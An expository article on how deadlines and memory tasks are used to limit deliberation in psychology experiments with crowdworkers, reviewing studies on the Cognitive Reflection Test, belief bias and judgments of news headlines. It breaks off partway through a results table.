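# Time pressure and cognitive load as ways to limit deliberation in question-answering experiments with crowdworkers

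## What it means to limit deliberation in an experiment

Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking that uses working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it. Intuition is fast, needs little effort or working memory, and may be right or wrong. To learn how deliberation affects people's answers, psychologists often try to limit it and see what changes, mostly by using time pressure or cognitive load. Time pressure is a deadline or an instruction to answer fast. Cognitive load is a second task that a person must do while answering a question, such as remembering a pattern of dots. Experimenters have used both methods with logic puzzles, probability problems, moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money, and many now run these experiments online with paid participants.

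### The bat-and-ball problem

Someone pays $1.10 altogether for a bat and a ball. If the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, what is the price of the ball?

The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the pair costs 2x + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the bat costs $1.05.

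A wrong answer that comes readily to mind is a lure. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* explains that 10 cents is a lure here because $1.10 splits very naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and the second piece looks like the answer. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, found evidence that the lure often occurs first even to people who end up right. Respondents had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents in the margins of the answer sheets, but never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the lure. People also did far better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Those numbers don't split easily, so people have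 to calculate.

Frederick combined the bat and ball with two more problems to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and respondents must say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (5 minutes; the lure is 100). In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and respondents must say when it covered half the lake (day 47; the lure is 24). The solutions are easy to follow once explained, yet among 3,428 respondents, most of them undergraduates, a third got none of the three right and only 17 percent got them all.

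### Why a deadline or a memory task should limit deliberation

In the older account of such errors, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation then either corrects or fails to correct. On this view, a person who says 5 cents has usually thought of 10 first, felt that something was wrong, and worked the problem out. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a careful version of this account in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They call the two kinds of thinking Type 1 and Type 2 (other writers call them System 1 and System 2), and they warn against the popular belief that errors always come from intuition and that deliberation always fixes them.

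Evans and Stanovich define deliberation as thinking that draws on working memory and lets people reason about suppositions without confusing them with facts. De Neys (2023) illustrates the role of memory with a multiplication problem in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. To multiply 220 by 30, a person can multiply 22 by 3, remember the 66, count the two zeros left out, and put them back to get 6,600. Each step takes time, and the person must remember its result during the next step.

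Deliberation takes a sequence of steps and needs working memory to hold the intermediate results, so experiments can limit it with a deadline or a memory task. A deadline cuts the sequence short, while a memory task takes up the space the intermediate results need. Someone who is remembering a pattern of dots while solving the bat-and-ball problem has less room for "suppose the ball costs 10 cents, then the bat costs...", the check that would show the tempting answer is wrong. Intuition needs little time or working memory, so it should be mostly unaffected.

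The lure also lets the experimenter predict the kind of error people will make. Frederick contrasts the bat-and-ball problem with finding the square root of 19,163, for which no number springs to mind. Without time to calculate, people could only guess at the root, and their guesses would scatter, whereas the bat-and-ball problem would draw them to a particular wrong answer. Evans and Stanovich rely on this difference when they cite experiments in which deadlines and cognitive load moved people towards a specific bias. They argue that if the manipulations had merely made the task harder, one would expect errors to be closer to random.

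Cognitive load acts on deliberation more directly than a deadline does, however. Evans and Stanovich define the difference between intuition and deliberation partly by the use of working memory, but treat speed as only typical of intuition. They call it a common fallacy to believe that a fast answer must be intuitive. A deadline works only if the deliberation a question needs takes longer than the time allowed, which may not be true for a quick thinker or an easy question.

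### De Neys's criticism and the replies to it

People still give most of their correct answers to problems with lures when deliberation is blocked, which suggests that those answers don't depend on it. In one of the largest studies that De Neys reviews, such constraints lowered average accuracy on classic bias problems only from 62 to 52 percent. De Neys argues against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation, and not intuition, can produce one kind of answer (here the correct one).

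Better evidence comes from the two-response design, in which each person gives a fast answer and then a considered answer to the same question. Bago and De Neys, in *Fast logic?*, used tight deadlines and concurrent loads across four experiments to keep the first answer intuitive. Participants in *Adieu Bias* had 3 seconds to give a first answer while remembering the positions of four dots in a grid. People who finished with the right answer often had it from the start, whereas the older, corrective account implies that they should mostly have started with the lure. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, questioned the corrective account with seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, the textbook case in its favour.

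According to the summary in *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, the vast majority of the analytical answers people give after rethinking were already there at the first stage. *reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* is more cautious, saying this is true of "many" of the trials with a correct final answer and adding that such trials are infrequent. The finding concerns the people who end up right, who may be a small minority on a hard problem with a lure. It is compatible with most people falling for the lure at both stages.

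De Neys also has a conceptual argument. Suppose that only deliberation could produce "5 cents". Then nothing in a person's intuition would mark "10 cents" as suspect, and the person would have to deliberate in order to find out whether to deliberate. De Neys's way out is to let intuition supply both answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it again. To put invented numbers on this, take a person for whom the lure has strength 0.9 and the right answer 0.2. U is 0.3, and with a threshold of 0.6 this person says 10 cents and moves on. For somebody with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, U is 0.9, and that person stops to think. If the model is roughly right, a deadline should matter mainly to the second person. It should cost little to a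 third, who has practised such problems until the right answer dominates. Nor does thinking longer guarantee a better answer, since De Neys allows that people also use deliberation to find reasons for the lure.

In a commentary printed with De Neys's article, Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak object that exclusivity is a straw man. They say theorists of reasoning have accepted for two decades that people can practise a rule until it becomes intuitive, as with some statistics teachers who can no longer imagine finding the basic axioms of probability difficult. De Neys answers that these theorists had the rare expert in mind and kept explaining ordinary people's correct answers by deliberation. The 2013 article by Evans and Stanovich partly supports each side. It counts well-practised decision rules among the intuitive processes, but it also holds that on many bias tasks, producing the better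 answer takes the kind of mental capacity that intelligence tests measure. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how common trained intuitions are, which only experiments can settle.

Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michal Bialek raise a more serious problem for interpreting correct fast answers. They accept that people seem to sense intuitively whether an argument is valid, but attribute this to surface features, such as a match between the wording of the premises and that of the conclusion. When they and their colleagues tested invalid arguments with the same match, the supposed logical intuition was just as strong. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* similarly warns that, in problems where a stereotype competes with a statistic, a sizeable fraction of the people who appear to use the statistic properly may be relying on irrelevant information. De Neys thinks it unlikely that people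 in so many domains rely on cues that merely happen to accompany the right answer. His argument rests on plausibility, whereas Handley and his colleagues have tested the question more directly for logical arguments. It is harder to see what surface cue would lead people to "5 cents" when they have to type the answer themselves.

Aliya Dewey proposes replacing exclusivity with the weaker claim that intuition may generate both answers but deliberation is still more likely to select one of them. Researchers could then label answers as probably intuitive or probably deliberate, provided they check the labels. De Neys does not strongly object, and agrees that correct answers to reasoning problems are slightly more common after deliberation.

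No theory in this family specifies how short a deadline or how heavy a load must be to prevent deliberation. A defender of exclusivity can therefore always say that people who answered correctly under a deadline still deliberated a little. De Neys concedes this, but adds that tighter deadlines and heavier loads have typically not changed the results. Experimenters can therefore claim to have reduced deliberation relative to another condition, but not to have eliminated it.

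### The causal question and the control condition

Neither a correct answer nor a lure, then, proves whether somebody deliberated. The experimenter has to ask about the causal effect of deliberation, which is the difference between the answer a person gives after deliberating and the answer the same person would have given without it.

Comparing people who happened to answer quickly with people who happened to answer slowly can confuse the effect of deliberation with differences in ability. Studies of this kind have often found that people who give the supposedly deliberate answer take longer, but these people also score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Suppose half of a sample know how to check the bat-and-ball answer. They take 20 seconds, and 80 percent of them get it right. The other half do not know how to check it, answer in 5 seconds, and get it right 20 percent of the time. The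 slow half's accuracy is 60 percentage points higher, yet making the fast half wait another 15 seconds might not improve theirs at all, because they would still not know how to check their answer.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People who have practised a rule may answer quickly and correctly, while people who are confused may take a long time and still be wrong. The introduction to *Slower is not always better* notes that people often take longer on problems in which intuition and analysis conflict, and according to De Neys this slowing appears even in people who then give the lure. A long response time can reflect conflict or distraction without any useful deliberation.

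Random assignment deals with this by making knowledge and ability about equal across the groups, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance would produce is an effect of the condition. How to interpret that difference depends on the comparison group. Many experiments compare a fast group with a slow group, whose members must wait a minimum time before answering (a time delay) or are told to think carefully. Suppose the fast group gets 50 percent right and the slow group gets 60 percent. The table adds a control condition, a group that answers at its own pace with no second task. All the figures are invented.

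| What is going on | Fast | Control | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed hurts, slowness does nothing | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Speed does nothing, slowness helps | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Some of each | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The gap between fast and slow is 10 points in every row. In the first row, advice to slow down has no effect, because people left alone already think for as long as it helps. In the second, the advice adds 10 points and the deadline has no effect. The middle column, the control condition, is needed to tell these cases apart. Comparing fast with control measures how much people's ordinary deliberation adds, and comparing slow with control measures how much further deliberation would add. A load experiment also needs a control condition, in which people answer the same questions with nothing extra to remember.

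### Crowdworkers

The pace participants choose for themselves depends on who they are. A crowdworker is a person paid per task through an online platform. Amazon launched the best-known platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that people did better than computers, such as labelling images. Social scientists soon began posting questionnaires there. Prolific, which started in Britain in 2014, recruits people specifically for research. On both platforms, a researcher posts a study with a stated payment, workers decide whether to take it, and the researcher reviews the submissions and pays through the platform. Hundreds of people can finish a short study within hours. They work on their own devices, with no experimenter in the room, and some have already taken part in many studies.

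A crowdworker who finishes early can start another paid task. Most of Frederick's respondents were students who received $8 for a 45-minute questionnaire, and they could not have earned another $8 by hurrying. If the chance to earn more leads crowdworkers in the control condition to rush, they will already resemble the fast group, and a deadline may appear harmless because they were deliberating little without one.

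## Which manipulations change accuracy, and by how much

Several research groups have found that deadlines lower crowdworkers' accuracy on problems with known answers. Memory tasks lower it too, usually by less. Making people wait before they answer has had much less effect than the common advice to slow down suggests, although one study found a benefit.

### Eighteen conditions, five problems

Isler and Yilmaz (2022) made the widest comparison in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*. They recruited 3,667 British residents through Prolific and randomly assigned them to 18 conditions of about 200 people each. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice problems, three of which made up the CRT. The fourth stated that all living things need water and that roses need water, and asked whether it follows that roses are living things. The conclusion is true,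 but it doesn't follow from the premises. The fifth described Claire, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The two control groups, one of which did a short writing task beforehand, scored about the same, so the researchers pooled them. On average, participants in these groups got 2.24 of the five problems right.

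Isler and Yilmaz express each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the groups. People with a 5-second limit got an average of 1.53 problems right, 0.71 fewer than the control group. The standard deviation was about 1.54, so d is 0.71 / 1.54 = 0.46. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the control group would outscore about 68 percent of the people with the 5-second limit. Because d has no units, it allows rough comparisons between experiments that used different tests.

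The averages in the table are calculated from the published score distributions. A minus sign marks a condition in which people did worse than the control group.

| Condition | Average correct (of 5) | d against control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rely on emotion | 1.44 | −0.53 |
| 5-second limit | 1.53 | −0.46 |
| 10-second limit | 1.64 | −0.38 |
| Remembering five dots in a 4 × 4 grid | 1.88 | −0.23 |
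| Remembering four dots in a 3 × 3 grid | 1.94 | −0.19 |
| Writing about a time when intuition worked well | 2.16 | −0.05 |
| 10-second delay | 2.22 | −0.01 |
| Control | 2.24 | |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.25 | 0.01 |
| 20-second delay | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| Writing about a time when reasoning worked well | 2.35 | 0.06 |
| £0.20 for each correct answer | 2.53 | 0.18 |
| Written justification of each answer | 2.55 | 0.19 |
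| Short debiasing training | 2.75 | 0.31 |
| Long debiasing training | 3.17 | 0.58 |

The two deadlines reduced the number of correct answers by between a quarter and a third. Many participants missed the deadline and could still answer, so these figures measure the effect of a visible clock and the words "Be quick!" rather than how well people can answer in exactly 5 or 10 seconds. The median time per question was 7 seconds with the 5-second limit, 9 seconds with the 10-second limit, and about 18 seconds in the control conditions, so these crowdworkers had some thinking time that a deadline could reduce.

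Remembering dots, which participants could see only while holding down two keys, lowered accuracy about half as much as the deadlines did. The larger grid with the extra dot lowered it only slightly more than the smaller one. The effect of load is also less certain than that of the deadlines. When Isler and Yilmaz compared the memory conditions with each control group separately, the difference was significant for only one of the two.

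The number of people an experiment needs depends on d. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of two groups needs about 16/d² people, which is about 100 for a d of 0.4 and 400 for a d of 0.2. An experimenter who uses a memory task instead of a deadline should therefore expect to pay for about four times as many participants. The extra cost may be worth it, because the deadlines in this experiment also produced more wrong answers that were not lures, and the memory tasks did not.

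The biggest drop in accuracy came from telling people that many believe emotion leads to good decisions, and asking them to rely on emotion rather than reason. Isler and Yilmaz recommend this method, but it is hard to interpret as a limit on deliberation because, unlike a deadline or a memory task, it suggests what kind of answer to give. A participant who has worked out that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 pence might still choose 10 pence, because that looks like the answer an emotional person would give.

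The training conditions help explain why forcing people to wait 10 or 20 seconds did not improve accuracy. People in the long version tried three questions that illustrate common biases, read why the tempting answers were wrong, and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. They then got 3.17 of the five test problems right, so people in the control condition must have had room to improve. Taking longer doesn't explain the gain, because the trained group spent a median of 127 seconds on the problems, less than the 139 seconds spent by people with the 20-second delay. Training probably taught people to expect a trick, whereas somebody who is confident that the ball costs 10 pence has no reason to use the extra seconds. De Neys's model implies the same, because a wait alone would not make anyone less certain. The training problems resembled the test problems, as Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge,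 so the effect might be smaller on other kinds of question.

### Telling people to hurry

Instructions alone can make crowdworkers less accurate, without a deadline. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll used only instructions, with 1,706 workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers in the fast condition were told to give the very first answer that came to mind, as quickly as possible. Those in the slow condition were told to reflect deeply on each problem. Both groups wrote a few sentences about their instruction, rated their willingness to follow it, and saw a reminder with every problem. The control group was told to give their best answers and take all the time they wanted.

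Every participant answered 12 statistical problems, two for each of six well-known biases. Accuracy was 58.9 percent in the control condition, 52.2 percent in the fast condition (6.7 percentage points lower) and 61.6 percent in the slow condition (2.7 points higher). The drop in the fast condition corresponds to a d of about 0.28, a smaller effect than Isler and Yilmaz found with a clock on the screen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of problem.

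| Problem | Fast | Control | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: is Linda more probably a bank teller or a feminist bank teller? | 35 | 39 | 42 |
| Probability matching: predict ten draws from a deck of seven 1s and three 2s | 30 | 36 | 38 |
| Default bias: take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death, or face a 10% risk from flu? | 72 | 71 | 73 |
| Base rates: how likely is a man to be an engineer, if 10% of his group are? | 63 | 71 | 77 |
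| Denominator neglect: which tray gives the best chance of a black marble? | 55 | 69 | 71 |
| Covariation: which data would show whether a drug works? | 59 | 67 | 69 |

Hurrying did the most harm on the marble problem and a similar problem in which people chose between bowls of sweets. One tray holds 4 black marbles among 50, another 2 among 25, and the smallest 1 among 10. The smallest tray gives the best chance of drawing a black marble, 10 percent compared with 8 percent for the other two, but the first is tempting because it has the most black marbles. To find the best tray, people have to turn counts into rates. In the vaccine problem they only have to compare 5 percent with 10 percent, and hurrying made no difference. We would expect this pattern if the instruction to hurry mainly disrupts calculation, though each figure for the fast group comes from 240 people answering two problems,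 and smaller differences between the rows may be chance.

Telling people to give the first answer that comes to mind has some of the same weakness as telling them to rely on emotion. Part of the 6.7-point loss may come from people who followed the instruction and reported a first thought they already suspected was wrong. A deadline is the cleaner manipulation for studying what people do when they are short of time.

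### Knowing the rule

Lawson and colleagues also asked whether time helps only people who know the rule a problem requires. At least a day before the main problems, workers answered two easier questions for each of the six kinds of problem. These questions required the same rule but had no lure. In one question for the Linda problem, workers ranked how likely it was that Sally's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that it was green and had Bluetooth speakers. Workers passed if they ranked the combination last, since two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Each worker scored 0, 1 or 2 for each rule.

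The scores predicted accuracy. In the control condition, workers who scored 0 on a rule solved 26.5 percent of the problems that matched it, and workers who scored 2 solved 68.5 percent. Part of this gap reflects general ability, because scores on the other five rules also predicted accuracy (from 35.6 to 66.3 percent on average). But the score on the matching rule was the better predictor in all 500 comparisons with randomly chosen rules.

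The researchers used these scores to test whether hurrying hurts some workers more than others. The fast instruction should mainly hurt people who know the rule but need time to use it, because experts can apply the rule at once and people who don't know it can't apply it at any speed. The estimates lean that way, with a loss of roughly 9 or 10 percentage points for workers who had answered both rule questions correctly and 2 or 3 points for those who had answered neither correctly. However, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100, and its size depended on what else the researchers included in the analysis, so they rightly call for caution. There was no sign that the slow instruction helped people who knew the rule more than it helped others.

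If the finding holds up, how much a deadline lowers accuracy depends on the sample as much as on the number of seconds. A deadline could appear to have no effect on people who have never learned the relevant rule, because they would answer wrongly even with more time. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the task needs no deliberation. A few earlier questions that use the same rule but have no tempting wrong answer would show whether participants know it.

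Differences between workers were much larger than the effect of the instructions. Workers who solved none of the three CRT problems got 42.0 percent of the statistical problems right, compared with 70.4 percent for those who solved all three. The gap between the fast and slow conditions was 9.4 percentage points, about as large as the gap between workers whose CRT scores differ by one.

Paying for correct answers raised accuracy little more than advising people to reflect. Lawson and colleagues promised another group $0.50 if their answer to one randomly chosen problem was right. This group's accuracy was about 60.5 percent, and whether the gain over the control group was significant depended on the analysis. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, paying £0.20 per correct answer raised scores by about 0.3 correct answers. Much larger sums may not help much either. Lawson and colleagues cite an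 experiment in Nairobi in which people could earn the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. They took substantially longer but did clearly better only on the CRT, where accuracy rose from about 35 to 48 percent. If crowdworkers in control conditions were holding back a lot of useful effort, paying for accuracy would probably have raised it more.

### Pressure and load in the laboratory

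Laboratory experiments can impose tighter limits because participants work at the experimenter's computers with the experimenter in the room. In *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making* (2017), later published as *On the consistency of cognitive load* (2021), Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta tested 120 students under a time limit, with three memory tasks, and without load. The students multiplied a one-digit number by a two-digit number and found the missing piece in visual patterns. They had 21 seconds per problem without load. Under time pressure, they had 5 seconds to type an answer or 3 seconds to click one.

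| Percentage correct | No load | Dots in a 4 × 4 grid | Eight-digit number | Spoken letters | 3- or 5-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 81 | 79 | 69 | 67 | 24 |
| Patterns | 60 | 58 | 53 | 51 | 35 |

In the letter task, the students heard a new letter every three seconds and had to click whenever it matched the one three letters earlier.

The 57-point loss in multiplication differs in kind from the much smaller deadline effects among crowdworkers, because Deck and colleagues counted a blank as a wrong answer. A student who was one second away from typing 126 for 7 × 18 scored the same as one who typed a wrong number. Five seconds was long enough to read a problem and type a number, since 98 percent of the students answered correctly when one of the factors was zero, but it wasn't long enough to multiply. Most of the lost accuracy may consist of calculations that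 students never finished, so an experimenter would learn little about people's intuitive answers from a limit like this.

The memory tasks are easier to interpret. Remembering dots had almost no effect on accuracy, while remembering eight digits lowered it by 12 points in multiplication and 7 in the pattern problems. Deck and colleagues note that digits might interfere with arithmetic because both involve numbers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern problems contained no numbers and the spoken letters lowered accuracy about as much as the digits did. The dots may just have been easier to remember, since students reproduced 60.5 percent of the dot patterns correctly, compared with 47.9 percent of the numbers.

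Remembering the number lowered multiplication accuracy by 18 points among the half of the students with higher CRT scores, and by only 4 points among the other half. This fits Lawson and colleagues' tentative result about rules, since in both cases accuracy fell most among people who would otherwise have put deliberation to good use. The 5-second limit lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in both halves, 56 and 58 points, presumably because hardly anyone can multiply that fast.

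Deck and colleagues also report that students whose scores fell more under one method tended to lose more under the others, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.56 in multiplication. They take this as evidence that all the methods disrupt the same kind of thinking. But the correlations are partly an artefact, because the researchers measured all of a student's losses from the same score without load, which was based on only four problems. A student who happened to do well on those four would appear to lose a lot under every method.

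Cognitive load reduced accuracy in arithmetic both in an experiment by Deck and Jahedi and in a direct replication. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated the experiment with 198 participants at Virginia Tech, using the original software. Accuracy in multiplication fell from 73.9 percent when people were remembering one digit to 59.4 percent when they were remembering eight (71.6 and 55.9 percent in the original). Accuracy in addition, which is easier, fell only from 97.7 to 94.6 percent. The original effects on risk-taking and patience, for which there are no correct answers, did not replicate.

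A memory task can lower accuracy by around 15 percentage points on problems that keep working memory busy, and hardly at all on problems that don't. The accuracy of Isler and Yilmaz's crowdworkers fell from 45 percent to 39 and 38 percent under load. This drop may have been smaller because they had to remember dots rather than digits. It may also be because more than half of their answers were wrong even without a load. If someone would have answered 10 pence without deliberating, remembering dots can't lower their accuracy.

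### Whether waiting helps

Isler and Yilmaz found a difference of d = 0.48 between the 5-second limit and the 20-second delay. Without a control group, they could not have told how much each manipulation contributed. Compared with the control group, the deadline had an effect of d = 0.46 and the delay only d = 0.02.

Two-response experiments also show that time pressure lowers accuracy, and that reconsidering brings it back to about the control group's level but no higher. Isler and Yilmaz had two groups answer each problem under a 5-second limit and then reconsider for at least 10 seconds. The groups' first answers were clearly worse than the control group's (d = 0.39 and 0.36), and their final answers were about the same as the control group's. In Lawson and colleagues' version, accuracy rose from 50.7 percent to 59.1 percent, compared with 58.9 percent in the control group.

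An earlier experiment by Isler, Yilmaz and a colleague, which Isler and Yilmaz cite as consistent with their own, also found no benefit from waiting. In it, 1,748 Prolific participants answered four verbal trick questions, such as what place you are in after you overtake the person in second place (the answer is second). One group was told to think for at least 20 seconds about each question. Their scores were within d = 0.05 of those of both control groups, while written justifications and debiasing training each raised scores by d = 0.4 to 0.5. However, the software did not enforce the delay, and about a third of the answers came early. The 2022 experiment prevented this by blocking answers until the time was up.

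*Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin, 2024) points the other way. Its 598 Prolific participants answered the three CRT problems and three newer ones of the same kind. One group had a limit of 30 seconds per question, another had to wait 60 seconds before answering, and a control group answered at its own pace. The published estimates imply that about 36 percent of answers were correct under the limit, 43 percent in the control condition and 49 percent with the delay, so the delay raised accuracy about as much as the limit lowered it.

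The length of the delay may explain the disagreement. A missing control group can't, because all of these experiments had one. Isler and Yilmaz's control participants already took about 18 seconds per question, so most of them would have met a 10-second delay without slowing down. That delay raised the median only to 20 seconds, and the 20-second delay raised it to 28. If Bilancini and colleagues' participants worked at a similar pace, a 60-second delay would have given them about 40 extra seconds. That is long enough to reconsider an answer of 10 pence and check it, but also to look the answer up, which would raise accuracy without any deliberation. Isler and Yilmaz describe their own delays as brief and suggest testing longer ones.

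Familiarity with the questions might also matter. People who remember the answer to the bat-and-ball problem gain nothing from more time, and Bilancini and colleagues found stronger effects on their three newer problems than on the full set. But the verbal trick questions in the earlier 20-second experiment were also less familiar, and waiting didn't help there. Bilancini and colleagues also report that the delay helped men but not women, though they hadn't planned this comparison and chance could easily have produced the difference between the sexes.

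Chance may account for most of the conflict. Bilancini and colleagues' evidence for a benefit looks strong (p = 0.003) when they treat all 3,588 answers as separate observations. But each participant gave six of those answers, and a person who gets one CRT problem right is likely to get others right. Counting correct answers per person instead raises the p-value from 0.003 to 0.060 for the benefit, and from 0.002 to 0.063 for the harm from the 30-second limit.

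Based on the published figures, the rough 95 percent range for the gain in accuracy is 0 to 13 percentage points for the 60-second delay, −5 to +6 for Isler and Yilmaz's 20-second delay, and −1 to +6 for Lawson and colleagues' instruction to reflect. A true gain of about 3 points would be compatible with all three ranges. Lawson and colleagues' own analyses were also inconclusive. Their slow condition was significantly more accurate than the control condition only after they adjusted for three tests of reflection and numeracy. The advantage weakened when they also adjusted for knowledge of the rules, because the slow group knew slightly more of them.

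The evidence that time pressure lowers accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that slowing down raises it. Lawson and colleagues found this harm in every version of their main analysis, and Isler and Yilmaz found it in all four of their conditions with a deadline. The difference in size between the two effects is less certain. When Lawson and colleagues dropped the fastest and slowest fifths of their participants, the estimated benefit of slowing down grew and the estimated harm from time pressure shrank, until the two were close in size. That analysis is hard to trust, because selecting people by how long they took undoes the random assignment. But it does show that these experiments could have missed a modest benefit from slowing down. A gain of 3 points amounts to a d of about 0.1, and detecting it reliably would take well over a thousand people in each group, while the slow groups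 in these three experiments had between 187 and 237.

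## Whether less deliberation makes judgments more biased

A bias is a systematic lean towards one kind of answer, such as calling every news story false. Deadlines and memory tasks make people less accurate, but this doesn't show that they make people more biased, because someone who guesses at random makes many mistakes without having a bias. The best evidence that they do comes from choices between gambles, where a one-second limit can double the effect of describing the same option as a gain or a loss, though people in those experiments may not have had time to look at both options. In judgments of political news, time pressure reduces accuracy without making people noticeably more partisan, and a large experiment on moral dilemmas found no effect.

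### How accuracy can fall while bias stays the same

Suppose people read 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. They call 69 of the true headlines true (hits) and 16 of the false headlines true (false alarms). Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish true headlines from false ones and how much they lean toward answering "true" or "false". The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader a weaker or stronger impression of truth. True headlines give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the reader answers "true" whenever the impression passes some threshold.

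Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines give. The response criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 69 percent becomes 0.5 and 16 percent becomes −1. In this example d′ is 1.5 and c is 0.25. A positive c means the reader leans towards "false". The table compares these readers with two other invented groups.

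| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 69 | 16 | 76.5% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Deadline lowers sensitivity | 60 | 23 | 68.5% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Deadline reverses the lean | 84 | 31 | 76.5% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

When the deadline lowers sensitivity, people believe seven more false headlines and nine fewer true ones. They have become worse at telling the two apart, but they lean towards "false" exactly as much as before. An experimenter who looked only at false headlines might wrongly conclude that hurrying makes people gullible. When the deadline instead reverses the lean, accuracy stays the same, but people go from doubting too much to believing too much.

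To measure bias, an experiment needs some items for which the tempting answer is right and others for which it is wrong. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, the tempting answer is wrong on every item.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, as in Isler and Yilmaz's problem about whether roses are living things. Evans and Stanovich argue that deadlines push people towards a specific bias. One of the experiments they rely on gave people 10 seconds to judge each syllogism, a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. The limit substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct decisions. Later experiments that showed people the problems for less time found no increase in belief bias.

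Some of the increase in belief bias under a deadline could result from lower accuracy. Researchers often measure belief bias as the percentage of believable conclusions that people accept minus the percentage of unbelievable ones. Suppose believability always moves a person's criterion for accepting a conclusion by 0.5, and a deadline only cuts their sensitivity to logic from 2 to 1. Without the deadline, this person accepts 89 percent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 77 percent of those with unbelievable ones, a gap of 12 points. With the deadline, the figures are 77 and 60 percent, a gap of 17 points. The gap for invalid arguments grows by the same amount. Measured belief bias therefore rises by almost half, even though believability has the same effect on the criterion.

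Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, used signal detection theory to avoid this problem. Earlier researchers had suggested that believability affects only the criterion, making people more willing to accept believable conclusions whether or not the argument is valid. Trippas and colleagues found that believability also affected how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, but only for complex syllogisms. This effect on accuracy disappeared under time pressure and among people with low cognitive capacity.

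Beliefs therefore seem to influence reasoning partly through deliberation. Perhaps people with time to think look harder for flaws in an argument when they doubt its conclusion. A deadline could remove that scrutiny without changing how readily people accept conclusions that sound true.

### True and false headlines

Political news allows a clearer test because two theories make opposite predictions about it. If people use deliberation mainly to defend their own party, time pressure should make them less partisan. If deliberation mainly corrects their mistakes, they should instead believe more false headlines under time pressure, whichever party the headlines favor.

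Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested whether less deliberation makes judgments more biased, using 1,012 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged the accuracy of 16 actual headlines from social media, half of them true. About 600 workers answered within 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and then answered again with no time limit and no dots to remember. The others answered once, at their own pace.

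The workers believed more false headlines in their hurried first answers than in their second answers. The published estimates imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate were about 1.5 times as high in the first answer, while the odds for true headlines hardly differed. In signal detection terms, this is a loss of sensitivity and a small shift towards "true". Workers were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their own party, but this tendency was about equally strong in both answers.

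Despite this null result, the partisan gap for false headlines could have grown or shrunk by more than half between answers without the experiment detecting it. The gap was 0.21 on the logarithmic scale of the analysis, and the 95 percent range for its change runs from −0.16 to 0.17. For true headlines the gap was about 0.5, so the same absolute change would be a much smaller share of it.

Time pressure may have made workers slightly more partisan. Hurried workers were less inclined than the control group to believe true headlines that suited the other party, and no less inclined to believe those that suited their own. But Bago and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the evidence for a difference was modest (p = 0.035). The hurried workers' second answers, given without time pressure, also differed from the control group's in much the same way, so either the workers stuck to their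 first answers or the groups differed from the start.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) measured ability and bias separately. They had 760 Prolific participants in the United States judge 32 headlines each, and paid £0.05 for every correct judgment. Half the participants had 6 seconds per headline and lost the bonus if they were late. The median answer took 6.9 seconds in a pilot without a time limit, so the 6-second limit was tight enough to hurry most people but not extreme.

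| | Control | 6-second limit | Change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 69.6% | −3.1 points |
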